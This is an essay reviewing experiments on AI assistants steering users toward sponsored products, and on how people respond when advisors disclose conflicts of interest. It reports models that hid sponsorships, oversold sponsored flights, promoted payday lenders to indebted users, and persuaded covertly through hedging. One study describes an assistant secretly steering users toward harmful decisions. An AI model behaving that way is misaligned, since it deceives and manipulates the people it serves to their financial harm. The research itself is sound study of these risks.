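Further tests by Wu and colleagues suggest that users take a risk if they catch an assistant favouring a sponsor and conclude that it will do so everywhere, or if they see it behave well and relax.

In one scenario, the user asked the model to book a specific flight that wasn't sponsored. The researchers recorded whether the model still brought up a sponsored alternative, whether it praised the alternative more than the user's choice, and whether it left out the sponsorship. In another, a student asked for help with a maths problem that the model could solve by itself, and the sponsors were study services. In the last, the user was in financial trouble and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans. For the study services and the lenders, the model's instructions were to promote the sponsor when this was necessary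 for the user's benefit.

The table gives results for four models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Ranges cover results for richer and poorer users, and for models with and without step-by-step reasoning where the researchers tested both. The first two columns of figures include only conversations in which the model brought up the sponsored flight.

| Model | Praised the sponsored flight more | Left out the sponsorship | Promoted a study service | Promoted a payday lender |
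|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0–4% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–34% | 65–74% | 39% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 18–51% | 81–99% | 0% | over 60% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 93–97% | 35–38% | 47% | over 60% |

A student who used GPT-5.1 for homework would never have seen it promote a study service, and might have concluded that it carried no advertising. If she later asked it about her debts, it would probably have suggested a payday lender. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender and rarely oversold the sponsored flight, but when it mentioned the flight, it nearly always failed to say that the airline was a sponsor. Because the models were this inconsistent, a user who judged them by a general impression of their honesty would often be wrong.

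Grok 4.1 Fast praised the sponsored flight most and was the most likely of the four models to mention the sponsorship. A user who became suspicious whenever she read the word "sponsored" would therefore have rightly suspected Grok. She would have suspected GPT-5.1 much less often, even though it brought up the sponsored flight in up to 94% of conversations.

Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight, such as a wrong price or duration. The models steered users mainly through emphasis and omission. On average, they concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues note that hiding the sponsorship makes it harder for users to judge how much to trust the models, and could break American rules on deceptive advertising. The concealment figures are among the least reliable, though. When Maier and colleagues compared judges on the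 same answers, one found concealed sponsorship in 5% of them and another in 33%.

Maier and colleagues found even more promotion of payday lenders, in 958 of 1,000 answers from open-weight models and all 200 from two OpenAI models. But they counted any answer that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so an answer warning the user against payday loans would count as promotion. They checked 30 answers and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 answers are too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 was a miscount, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, which would still leave a large majority of answers promoting the loans.

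Users who suspect steering can reduce it by changing their request, but they have to think of doing so. When Maier and colleagues added a request to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations from the open-weight models fell from 47% to 1%. The word "cheapest" must explain part of the drop, since asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight lowered the rate to 2.4%.

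### Two thousand people choosing a book

The tests on models had no human users, so they can't show whether people would follow the steering or notice it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, using 2,012 recruits in the United States who regularly read ebooks. They registered their predictions in advance.

Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive after the study. The system randomly marked a fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

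Participants shopped in one of five ways. The first group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of the results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The second group's chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The third group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. The fourth group got the same persuasion, but saw a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each of those products. The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

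Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the group average.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after debriefing |
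|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placing the sponsored books first, on the search page or in the chat, made little difference to how often they were chosen. Persuasion raised that rate substantially with all five models. Even covert persuasion, which had to be milder to stay hidden, led to far more choices of sponsored books than placement did.

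Few people noticed the chatbot's bias. In the group that got open persuasion without labels, 22.3% reported any bias, compared with 14.6% in the covert group. The difficulty was mostly in becoming suspicious, since those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured (80% accuracy under open persuasion and 68% under covert persuasion).

Salvi and colleagues also found that the chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and praised it more warmly. But the best predictor of a sponsored choice was hedging, in which the chatbot attached caveats and warnings to the other books. The next best was describing those books flatly and briefly. These links may not be causal, because the models chose their tactics during each conversation, and some conversations may have both invited more hedging and involved more persuadable people.

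Still, the hedging matters for anyone deciding whether to believe a warning. These warnings were used to sell something, so a careful listener should discount them heavily. A shopper who had learned to distrust praise but trust caution would have been easy to steer.

The labels and the warning beforehand reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, since the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. The group with labels also took part in a separate study about three weeks after the group without them, so the two may have differed in other ways. Still, the labels seem to have fallen far short of undoing the persuasion, because more than half of the people who saw them chose a sponsored book. Researchers have tested disclosure by human advisors for much longer,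 and the results are just as discouraging for its supporters.

The low detection score in the labelled group is harder to interpret. Participants were asked about bias, and some may have understood the label but not considered it biased to recommend an openly sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to how the chatbot argued.

### Why people miss it, and how they react when told

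Qiu and Mei offer a definition that helps to explain why so few people noticed. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities,

*P*(*x* | *do*(π)) − *P*(*x* | *do*(∅)),

where *x* is the choice of the promoted product, *do*(π) means that the company intervenes in the model's answers and *do*(∅) that it does not. They measure the difference for a given user in a given conversation.

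An experimenter can estimate how likely people are to choose a sponsored product with and without persuasion by giving different groups different chatbots. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 26.8% did when it described the books neutrally, so persuasion accounts for 34.4 percentage points. If persuasion put nobody off sponsored books, about 27 of every 61 people who chose one after persuasion would have done so anyway, and 34 changed their choice because of the chatbot. But each person had only one conversation and couldn't see what the chatbot would have said without a sponsor.

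The sponsored books were as good as the rest, so their quality didn't reveal the steering either. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a choice between keeping the book and taking a $1 bonus. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every group, with no reliable differences. People who had gone along with the chatbot valued their choice about as much as people who had used the search page. In that sense, missing the steering did these shoppers little harm, though it would have done more if the sponsored books had been worse or more expensive, as the flights were.

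The researchers then told participants about the sponsored books and the purpose of the experiment, and offered them the same choice again. In the three groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Roughly a third had kept it the first time, so about one in seven of them changed their mind, while the rest stuck with their choice even after learning how the chatbot had influenced it.

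The fall was almost identical in the group with labels, although these participants had known about the sponsorship from the start. They seem to have treated the researchers' explanation as new information. It may have sounded more alarming than a label because a person was describing what the chatbot was meant to do.

The size of the fall also had little to do with how much steering had taken place. The chatbot that only placed sponsored books first had hardly influenced anyone, yet the share who kept their book fell by 3.2 points in that group. Open persuasion moved about six times as many choices as that, if one takes 20% as the baseline, but added only about 2 points to the fall. (The baseline is rough, and the researchers don't report a direct test of this difference.)

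None of this measures distrust of the advisor. Someone who swaps the book for a dollar thinks less of the book than before, but may still trust the chatbot's next recommendation just as much. Participants also had only one session, so they had no chance to grow wary over time.

### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

People who ask a chatbot to plan a trip or explain code may be less prepared for salesmanship than shoppers are. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and put advertisements in its answers to such requests. It inferred the user's interests and personality from the conversation and chose a product from a list to match the topic.

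In one study, 179 participants were assigned to a chatbot with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements, or with a notice disclosing the advertising. Even with the notice, which appeared in the bottom right of the screen, 49% of participants did not spot any advertisements. People often saw that the chatbot had mentioned a product but didn't think of the mention as an advertisement. Very few clicked on the notice, and several instead asked the chatbot about the advertising, which meant relying on the advisor under suspicion to explain its own conflict of interest.

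Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. When the chatbot disclosed the advertising, they found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. Once they knew about the practice, they described it as manipulative and deceptive.

People trusted the chatbot that secretly advertised more than the one that didn't advertise, and they trusted it less when it disclosed the advertising. A company going only by these ratings would conclude that it should advertise without saying so. The study had 179 people in three groups, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Because people rated the chatbot as a whole, we also can't tell whether they doubted only the product mentions or everything else too.

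Tang and colleagues also ran the model through standard benchmarks with and without the instruction to advertise, and its performance fell by roughly 2% on some of them with the instruction. This is close to the test a user would need to learn whether a company's advertising has made its model worse at other tasks. A loss of that size gives little reason to doubt a drug warning, although the benchmarks weren't designed to count missed warnings, and a model trained to sell might lose more.

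### What suspicion follows

Some users become suspicious without prompting, but their suspicion is weak evidence of bias. The figures from Salvi and colleagues imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally, against 14.6% when it was covertly persuading them. Suppose a user initially thinks her assistant is equally likely to be neutral or covertly persuading her. If she senses bias, the chance of covert persuasion rises from 50% to about 60%. If she senses none, it falls only to 49%, so she learns almost nothing from an assistant seeming impartial.

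A client's suspicion then probably depends on what other people tell her and on visible signs such as a label. These can lead her to the right conclusion, as when someone reads that a company has sold its recommendations and starts checking them. But they correspond only loosely to actual steering. In the study by Tang and colleagues, both chatbots advertised, but people trusted the labelled one less. The small traders had the opposite problem, because nothing on the page prompted them to think about the underwriter.

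News reports may drive suspicion of real assistants more than actual bias does. This is a guess, since none of these studies measured the effect of news reports, but it fits the evidence. If it is right, a company that announces labelled advertisements below its assistant's answers, and keeps them out of the answers themselves, would give users plenty of reason for suspicion even though there was little steering to find, while most users of an assistant quietly instructed to favour sponsors would probably go on trusting it.

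## Experiments on disclosing a conflict of interest

If people seldom grow suspicious by themselves, one remedy is to require advisors to disclose what they stand to gain. Regulators of medicine, finance and accounting have relied on disclosure for decades. It should help clients match their trust more closely to an advisor's reliability, but in many experiments clients haven't known how much to discount the advice, and advisors have responded by giving worse advice.

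### Jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure by asking students to guess the value of jars of coins. Cain gives the details in a doctoral thesis with the same title. Each of the 147 students played either an advisor or a client for six rounds, with a new jar in each round. Advisors knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, and examined it closely before writing down a suggested value. Clients read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made an estimate.

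Clients earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value and less for larger errors, down to nothing for errors of more than $5. Some advisors earned money on the same scale, so they wanted their clients to be accurate. The others earned more the further their client overestimated, from $1 for an overestimate of 50 cents to $5.50 for one of more than $5. Some of these advisors' clients read a note disclosing this incentive, in large bold type directly under the suggestion. The rest learned nothing about how their advisor earned money.

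Advisors also privately wrote down what they thought each jar was worth, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The gap between this estimate and their suggestion measures how much they exaggerated. All figures in the table are averages per jar, and the jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Advisor gains from accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
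| Exaggeration over private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Clients did allow for the conflict, but not by enough. Their estimates went from $3.35 below the average suggestion to $6.02 below it, an extra discount of $2.67, while the suggestions rose by $4. Clients who read the disclosure earned about a fifth less than those who knew nothing of the conflict, and their advisors earned about a quarter more. (Both differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.)

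The clients who read the disclosure were almost exactly right on average, but their individual estimates were further off than those of clients who saw no disclosure, probably because some hardly discounted the advice and others discounted it heavily. People also tended to undervalue the jars. Even among advisors with no reason to lie, private estimates averaged only $15.62. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the true value than honest advice, and a client who sensibly discounted it could end up with a worse estimate.

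A second experiment in Cain's thesis avoided this problem by asking 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which they could judge better. Each client kept the same advisor throughout, and advisors had to write out the disclosure by hand. Conflicted advisors suggested prices about $31,000 above their own private estimates without disclosure and about $52,000 above with it. Clients discounted the disclosed advice by about $14,000 more, but the suggestions were about $19,000 higher. Clients' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a house with disclosure, and this time the fall was statistically significant.

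### Why disclosure backfired

Disclosing a conflict of interest can lead advisors to give more biased advice. Most professional advisors feel some duty to their clients and feel guilty about misleading them, but exaggeration can seem fair once the client has read a warning. Psychologists call this moral licensing. Advisors may also exaggerate as a tactic, because they expect the client to discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

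The difference matters for an AI assistant. If labelled recommendations sell less, a company that trains its assistant to increase sales might end up with one that pushes those recommendations harder, without anyone feeling less guilty. The experiment on sponsored labels by Salvi and colleagues could not have detected this, because their chatbots had the same instructions to persuade with and without the label.

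Clients find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people lived in the United States (then 281 million). Before answering, they saw a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some also read that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. Students gave higher answers after seeing the high figure than after seeing the low one, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

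Even a client who could ignore the advisor's number would have trouble replacing it with a better one. She would need to know how much the money tempted this particular advisor and how the advisor had reacted to having to disclose it. The careful listener in economists' models knows both, but the students had only one sentence of information.

### When disclosure does less harm

Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, replicated and extended the coin-jar study and found that the effect of disclosure depends on how much more the advisor knows than the client. Disclosure may help when the gap is small, because clients can rely on their own judgment. When the gap is large, they lose more by turning away from the advice. Disclosure is therefore less promising for credence goods, where clients usually seek advice because of that gap.

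Robertson also distinguished advice that was actually biased from advice that merely came from someone with a conflict. In the second case, which was more common, disclosure may hurt people by leading them to discount sound advice. This is a small version of blanket scepticism, within a single topic. Disclosure did improve people's decisions when an unbiased advisor was also available, but people were poor judges of when they needed one.

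Other researchers have asked whether the coin-jar result holds when advisors have something to lose. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure could reduce bias when advisors faced sanctions. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

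In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that the experiments with encouraging results are often unrealistic. They argue that disclosure works best when the experiment makes it obvious that the advisor is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict may be sincere, and patients seldom catch anyone in a lie. Cain is defending an earlier finding, but the objection is good and also applies to AI assistants. Their users can switch to a competitor but rarely get proof that an answer was biased. The original experiment was unrealistic in the opposite way, because its advisors were anonymous and had no reputation to lose.

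### Less trust but more compliance

In the coin-jar experiment, clients trusted the advice too much. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people may also follow advice they don't trust.

Members of the public in Pittsburgh chose between two lotteries, each a roll of a die for small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a trial run preferred it. A stranger acting as the advisor handed the client a written recommendation and both lists of prizes, then watched the client choose. Advisors with a conflict got a prize only if the client chose lottery B. Some had to disclose this on the form, while others had to keep quiet about it.

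Disclosing the conflict raised the share of clients who took the worse lottery, B, from 42% to 76%. Yet among clients whose advisor recommended B, disclosure lowered average trust in the advice from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. These clients also felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because "I get a prize if you choose B" can sound like a request for a favour. Clients who received a disclosure were also less pleased with their choice. With larger prizes the effect was, if anything, stronger, with disclosure raising the share who took the worse lottery from 30% to 75%.

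Sah and colleagues next changed how clients learned of the conflict. In one experiment, 92% of clients followed the bad advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict personally. When clients instead read about the conflict in their own instructions and were told that the advisor knew this, 72% followed the advice. When they were told that the advisor didn't know, 47% did. Trust was about equally low in all three groups, so knowing about the conflict seems to have lowered trust, while the pressure to follow the advice came from the social situation.

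Privacy also helped clients reject bad advice. In another experiment, 88% of clients took the worse lottery on their advisor's recommendation when the advisor had disclosed the conflict and was watching. The figure dropped to 50% once the advisor had left and clients could change their minds, and it was 59% among clients who decided only after the advisor had left. That is still far above the 15% who followed the same advice in private without a disclosure. Some clients who followed the advice after a disclosure, even in private, may have wanted to be kind or may have minded that the advisor would eventually find out what they chose.

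A client may also worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found that this worry persists whether the conflict is large or small, and whether the advisor disclosed it voluntarily or because the law required it. The worry is weaker when someone other than the advisor discloses the conflict.

People usually read a chatbot's answer alone, with no advisor waiting to see what they do, so they probably feel much less of this pressure. Researchers who study AI assistants could still be misled if they measure trust only by what people choose. In these experiments, that method would have led them to conclude that disclosure increased trust.

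The lottery experiments also cast some doubt on moral licensing. Four of them compared conflicted advisors who had to disclose with others who didn't. Across the four experiments, about 79% of each group recommended the worse lottery. These advisors could only recommend A or B, though, so they couldn't exaggerate by degrees as the coin-jar advisors did.

One result does fit licensing. In the first experiment, advisors whose clients had taken B could privately pick either lottery for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% picked the better lottery, compared with 33% of those who had not. The advisors who didn't disclose may have been trying to convince themselves that B was good. When the experiment was repeated with larger prizes, the difference was smaller, was based on only 32 advisors, and could easily have been due to chance.

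### Advisors who prefer to have nothing to disclose

In all these experiments, the advisors had no way to avoid their conflict of interest. Real advisors often have a choice, since a doctor can turn down a drug company's gifts and a technology company can decide not to sell advertising. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that the prospect of disclosure can affect whether advisors accept a conflict.

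The first experiment confirmed that disclosure backfires when advisors can't avoid the conflict. Clients had to estimate how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. They saw only nine of the dots, while their advisors knew the right number. Clients earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of that number, and advisors earned up to $10 if their client guessed too high. Without disclosure, the advice averaged 29 dots too high and the clients' estimates averaged 14 too high. With disclosure, those averages rose to 92 and 100. Clients who read the disclosure said they trusted the advice less, but on average they did not discount it at all. Embarrassment is unlikely to explain this, because clients and advisors never met.

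Sah and Loewenstein then let a new set of advisors choose how to earn their money. They could take $5 if the client was accurate, or accept a conflict and take $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. The share of advisors who accepted the conflict was 63% when clients would not learn of the choice and 33% when they would. As a result, average advice was only 8 dots too high with disclosure, compared with 62 without it, and 35% of clients got the number right, compared with 14%. Most of the advisors who refused the conflict gave an ethical reason, and refusing cost them money on average.

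A larger experiment with 248 pairs added a group of advisors who could decide whether to disclose. In this group, 24% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% under mandatory disclosure and 39% without disclosure. Clients also rated how much they trusted the advice, from 1 to 5.

| | Advisor refused the conflict | Advisor accepted the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 3.91 | 2.86 |
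| Voluntary disclosure | 3.91 | 2.80 |

Without disclosure, clients trusted conflicted and unconflicted advisors about equally, although the conflicted ones gave much worse advice. With disclosure, they trusted the unconflicted advisors more and the conflicted ones less, so their trust better matched the quality of the advice. This is the best evidence from these experiments that disclosure can help people tell good advice from bad.

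Voluntary disclosure probably worked so well because the clients were told when an advisor had chosen not to disclose. In everyday life, people may not notice that a disclosure is missing. Sah and Loewenstein point out that films released without a preview for critics earn more than films with bad reviews, apparently because some filmgoers don't ask why there are no reviews. Users of an AI assistant that never mentions advertising could similarly fail to ask why it doesn't.

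A company that runs an assistant can choose whether to take advertisers' money, which makes it in some ways more like these advisors than those with the coin jars. But refusing the money would mean giving up far more than a few dollars, and the advisors' ethical reasons may not apply to a business.

### Patients who look up a doctor's payments

The experiments with jars, dots and lotteries leave out the long relationships that people have with real advisors. In *Effects of Public Disclosure of Industry Payments to Physicians on Patient Trust*, Hwong, Sah and Lehmann (2017) studied disclosure in medicine with 278 adults who had seen a healthcare provider in the past year. All but a control group searched for doctors on a website that listed payments from drug and device companies. They were randomly assigned to see doctors who had received nothing, $250 to $300, or more than $13,000.

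Participants rated the highly paid doctors as less honest than the unpaid ones (an average of 2.75 against 3.36) and lower on fidelity, which roughly means loyalty to the patient (2.89 against 3.19). Ratings of competence did not change. Participants seem to have treated the money as evidence about the doctor's motives but not the doctor's skill, much as Mayer and colleagues' account of trust would suggest.

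Disclosure can even make an advisor more persuasive. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure did this by increasing readers' trust in the blogger's expertise. The effect weakened when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

Hwong and colleagues also tested whether distrust of a doctor spread to other people and companies. Seeing the website did not change trust in the medical profession or in the drug and device industry that had made the payments, so the distrust apparently stayed with the one doctor. But the experiment split 278 people among four groups and could have missed a small spillover, and *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* linked the launch of a national payments database to lower trust in the profession as well.

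Most participants were judging strangers. Only 7.9% of them, about 22 people, found their own doctor on the website. These participants rated their doctor's honesty and fidelity lower the more the doctor had received. Rose, Sah and colleagues tested real relationships more directly in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* by mailing disclosures to patients. The patients learned about their doctors' financial ties, but their trust in the doctor and the hospital did not change significantly. This may be because, according to earlier research that Cain cites, many patients accept that payments influence doctors in general but few can imagine it of their own doctor.

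Someone who has relied on the same AI assistant for years might make a similar exception for it. If so, experiments that use an unfamiliar chatbot will overstate how much a disclosure reduces trust.

### Signs of marketing in the doctor's office

Patients can suspect a conflict without consulting a website, because they can see a company's logo on the doctor's wall. In *Pharmaceutical marketing and patient trust*, Makowska, Ozaki and Ozieranski (2026) asked 1,057 people in Poland in May 2023 whether they had ever noticed six kinds of marketing aimed at doctors. More than four in five had noticed at least one. Respondents also rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10, with an average of 6.3 for doctors and 5.0 for drug companies.

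| What the patient had experienced | Trust in doctors, yes / no | Trust in drug companies, yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a company logo in the office | 6.1 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 5.2 |
| Met a sales representative | 6.1 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 5.2 |
| Waited longer because of a representative | 6.0 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 5.2 |
| Received a free drug sample | 6.5 / 6.2 | 5.1 / 5.0 |

People who had seen a logo or a representative trusted both doctors and drug companies slightly less. Those who had received a free sample trusted doctors slightly more, although samples are a marketing tool that can start a patient on a more expensive drug. Makowska and colleagues suggest that patients see the sample as a benefit to themselves. If so, people judge a commercial tie partly by whether they gain from it, which is a poor guide to whether it biases the advice. People might be just as lenient toward an assistant that is free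 because advertisers pay for it.

Makowska and colleagues found only associations, so the marketing may not have caused the distrust. People who already distrust doctors may be quicker to notice a logo and more likely to remember it. Long waits are annoying whoever causes them, so the wait itself may explain some of the distrust. The differences are also small, at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

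Still, the survey is useful because, unlike in the experiments, nobody told these patients about a payment. They had to draw their own conclusions from what they saw, as the woman with the mattress recommendation does. The survey also asked about doctors in general, so if seeing one doctor's logo did lower these ratings, distrust had spread from that doctor to the profession, contrary to what Hwong and colleagues found.

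### Advice that the payment could not influence

Nearly all of these experiments disclosed a single conflict and then measured how people responded to advice that the conflict could bias. In the coin-jar experiments, conflicted advisors gave advice only about jars whose value they wanted to inflate, so the clients' estimates can't show whether clients distrusted only that advice or everything the advisor said. The experiments with dots and lotteries have the same limitation.

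The honesty ratings that Hwong and colleagues collected come closer to measuring general trust, since honesty could affect everything a doctor says. But a patient who rates a doctor as less honest may be thinking only of prescriptions for drugs made by the company that paid the doctor. She might still believe the doctor's warning about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, especially since she considers the doctor just as competent as before.

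A small addition to the coin-jar experiment would distinguish these possibilities. After several rounds with a disclosed conflict, the same advisor could help the same client with a different task, with both knowing that the advisor now earned money only if the client was accurate. A client who relied on the advisor again would show local discounting, while one who kept discounting the advice would show global distrust.

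## Experiments on how far distrust spreads

Nobody seems to have added that second task to the coin-jar experiment, but researchers have done related studies. In some, people used one AI for several tasks in which it had nothing to gain. In others, people saw a dishonest assistant and were then asked what they thought of assistants in general. Long before chatbots, psychologists had reasons to expect dishonesty to damage trust more widely than error.

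### Why a lie may count for more than a mistake

Someone who recommends a bad mattress may have made an honest mistake or been paid to recommend it. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer argued that people draw different conclusions from the two. People expect an honest person to tell the truth nearly all the time, but they know that a dishonest person usually does too, because it is usually in their interest. A lie is therefore strong evidence that someone is dishonest. When people judge skill, however, one success may reveal more than one failure, because a good doctor sometimes gets a diagnosis wrong, while a poor one is very unlikely to make a brilliant diagnosis.

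John Skowronski and Donal Carlston similarly argued, in a 1989 review of research on how people form impressions of each other, that people give most weight to behaviour that separates one type of person from another. This is bad behaviour when they judge honesty and good behaviour when they judge ability. Extreme behaviour separates the types better than mild behaviour, so an assistant that leans slightly towards a sponsor should lose less of its reputation than one that invents a medical study for the sponsor's benefit.

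Suppose a listener thinks her advisor is as likely to be honest as dishonest. Honest advisors slant 1 answer in 100, and dishonest ones slant 20. If she catches a slanted answer, the chance that the advisor is dishonest rises from 50% to 95%. Now suppose she wonders about the advisor's ability instead, and that able advisors get 10 answers in 100 wrong while less able ones get 30 wrong. One wrong answer raises the chance that the advisor is less able from 50% to only 75%.

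These conclusions are about the advisor, and distrusting the advisor's other statements requires a further inference. The woman with the mattress could be 95% sure that her assistant is dishonest and still believe its warning about warfarin, unless she also thinks the dishonesty affects answers nobody paid for. The asymmetry between lies and mistakes explains why she might quickly judge the assistant harshly, but not whether she would distrust everything it says.

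Reeder and Brewer were also writing about people. Users know that a doctor can have a bad day, but they may not expect a machine to have one, so they may see its mistake as a permanent fault. If so, the difference between lies and mistakes could be smaller for an AI assistant.

### How a suspected motive changes a message

People also read a message differently once they suspect a motive behind it. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright used the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn over their lives about how others try to influence them. When a shopper recognises a remark as a sales tactic, its meaning changes for her. If a friend tells her that many people with bad backs like a certain mattress, she takes it as information, but she hears the same remark as a pitch when it comes from someone on commission. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) summarises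 later research as finding that consumers scrutinise a recommendation more when the commercial motive is easy to see.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) measured this change in people who had just talked to an AI. In the experiment, 488 people asked an assistant for advice on a subject they picked from a short list. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to steer each person towards something harmful, such as risky decisions for someone who asked about managing money. For 250 of the participants, the conversation looked like any other. These participants rated the advice from 1 to 7, learned about the hidden aim, then rated the same advice again.

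After the researchers told participants about the assistant's motive and its manipulative tactics, the participants' average rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93, and their rating of its bias rose from 4.30 to 5.28. Their intention to act on it fell less, from 4.24 to 3.63. The advice had not changed, and they had learned nothing new about its subject. Knowledge of the motive accounts for only part of the change, because participants also learned about the tactics. An accuracy rating of 3.93 is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so the average participant rated the advice lower without rejecting it.

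In 1996, the psychologist Steven Fein described a suspicious person as someone who keeps several explanations of another person's behaviour in mind without being sure which is right. People usually assume that a statement reflects what the speaker really thinks, even when they know the speaker had little choice about making it. Fein found that they do this less when they have a reason to suspect an ulterior motive, because they think harder about why the speaker made the statement.

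Suspicion of this kind could lead people to discount only the advice that someone might gain from. A woman who thinks hard about why an assistant praised one mattress may also ask who would gain from its warning about ibuprofen and, if she can think of nobody, believe the warning. But asking takes time and inclination, and someone who has already caught an advertiser lying may not bother.

### From one deceptive advertisement to the next

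In four studies published in 2007 as *The Defensive Consumer*, Peter Darke and Robin Ritchie exposed people to a deceptive advertisement and then measured how they responded to later ones. Once people recognized the deception, they believed later advertisements less, whether these came from the company that had deceived them or from one that had done nothing wrong.

Darke and Ritchie attributed this to what they called defensive stereotyping. The first deception lowered people's opinion of advertising and marketing in general, and they applied that opinion to whatever advertisement they saw next. Fein's suspicious listeners thought harder about the particular speaker, whereas these consumers relied on a general belief, which took less thought. They may have reacted differently because they had actually been fooled, and people who feel foolish have a reason to protect themselves.

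The experiments are strong evidence that distrust can spread from one seller to another, but weaker evidence of global distrust, because every later message was also an advertisement. The second company had as much to gain from exaggerating as the first, so people who had just learned how misleading advertisements can be had some reason to discount its claims too. Darke and Ritchie did not test whether the same people became less willing to believe someone with nothing to sell, or doubted a company's statements on subjects where it had no reason to mislead them.

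An AI assistant may make both kinds of statement in the same conversation and the same tone, such as recommending a sponsored mattress and checking a drug interaction. A user who treats everything the assistant says as advertising, as these consumers might have, would discount both answers, while a user who treats only its shopping answers that way would discount just the mattress recommendation.

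### One assistant, several tasks

People can carry beliefs from one task to another even when nobody has a motive to mislead them. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, where 240 people used one simulated AI to look for grammar mistakes, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task in random order.

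In every round, participants chose between answering themselves and letting the AI answer, and then saw the right answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel and 90% with the pictures.

Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. Biswas and colleagues conclude that users form a general expectation of an AI and carry it from task to task.

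The size of this carry-over is uncertain because a person who trusts machines gives high numbers in every task, which would produce the same pattern without any spillover. When Biswas and colleagues removed stable differences between people, a 10-point difference carried over as only 0.4 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. That estimate is probably too low. Someone who happens to start the second task with unusually high hopes tends to finish it with high hopes too. If they then start the third at their normal level, the drop looks like the opposite of carry-over.

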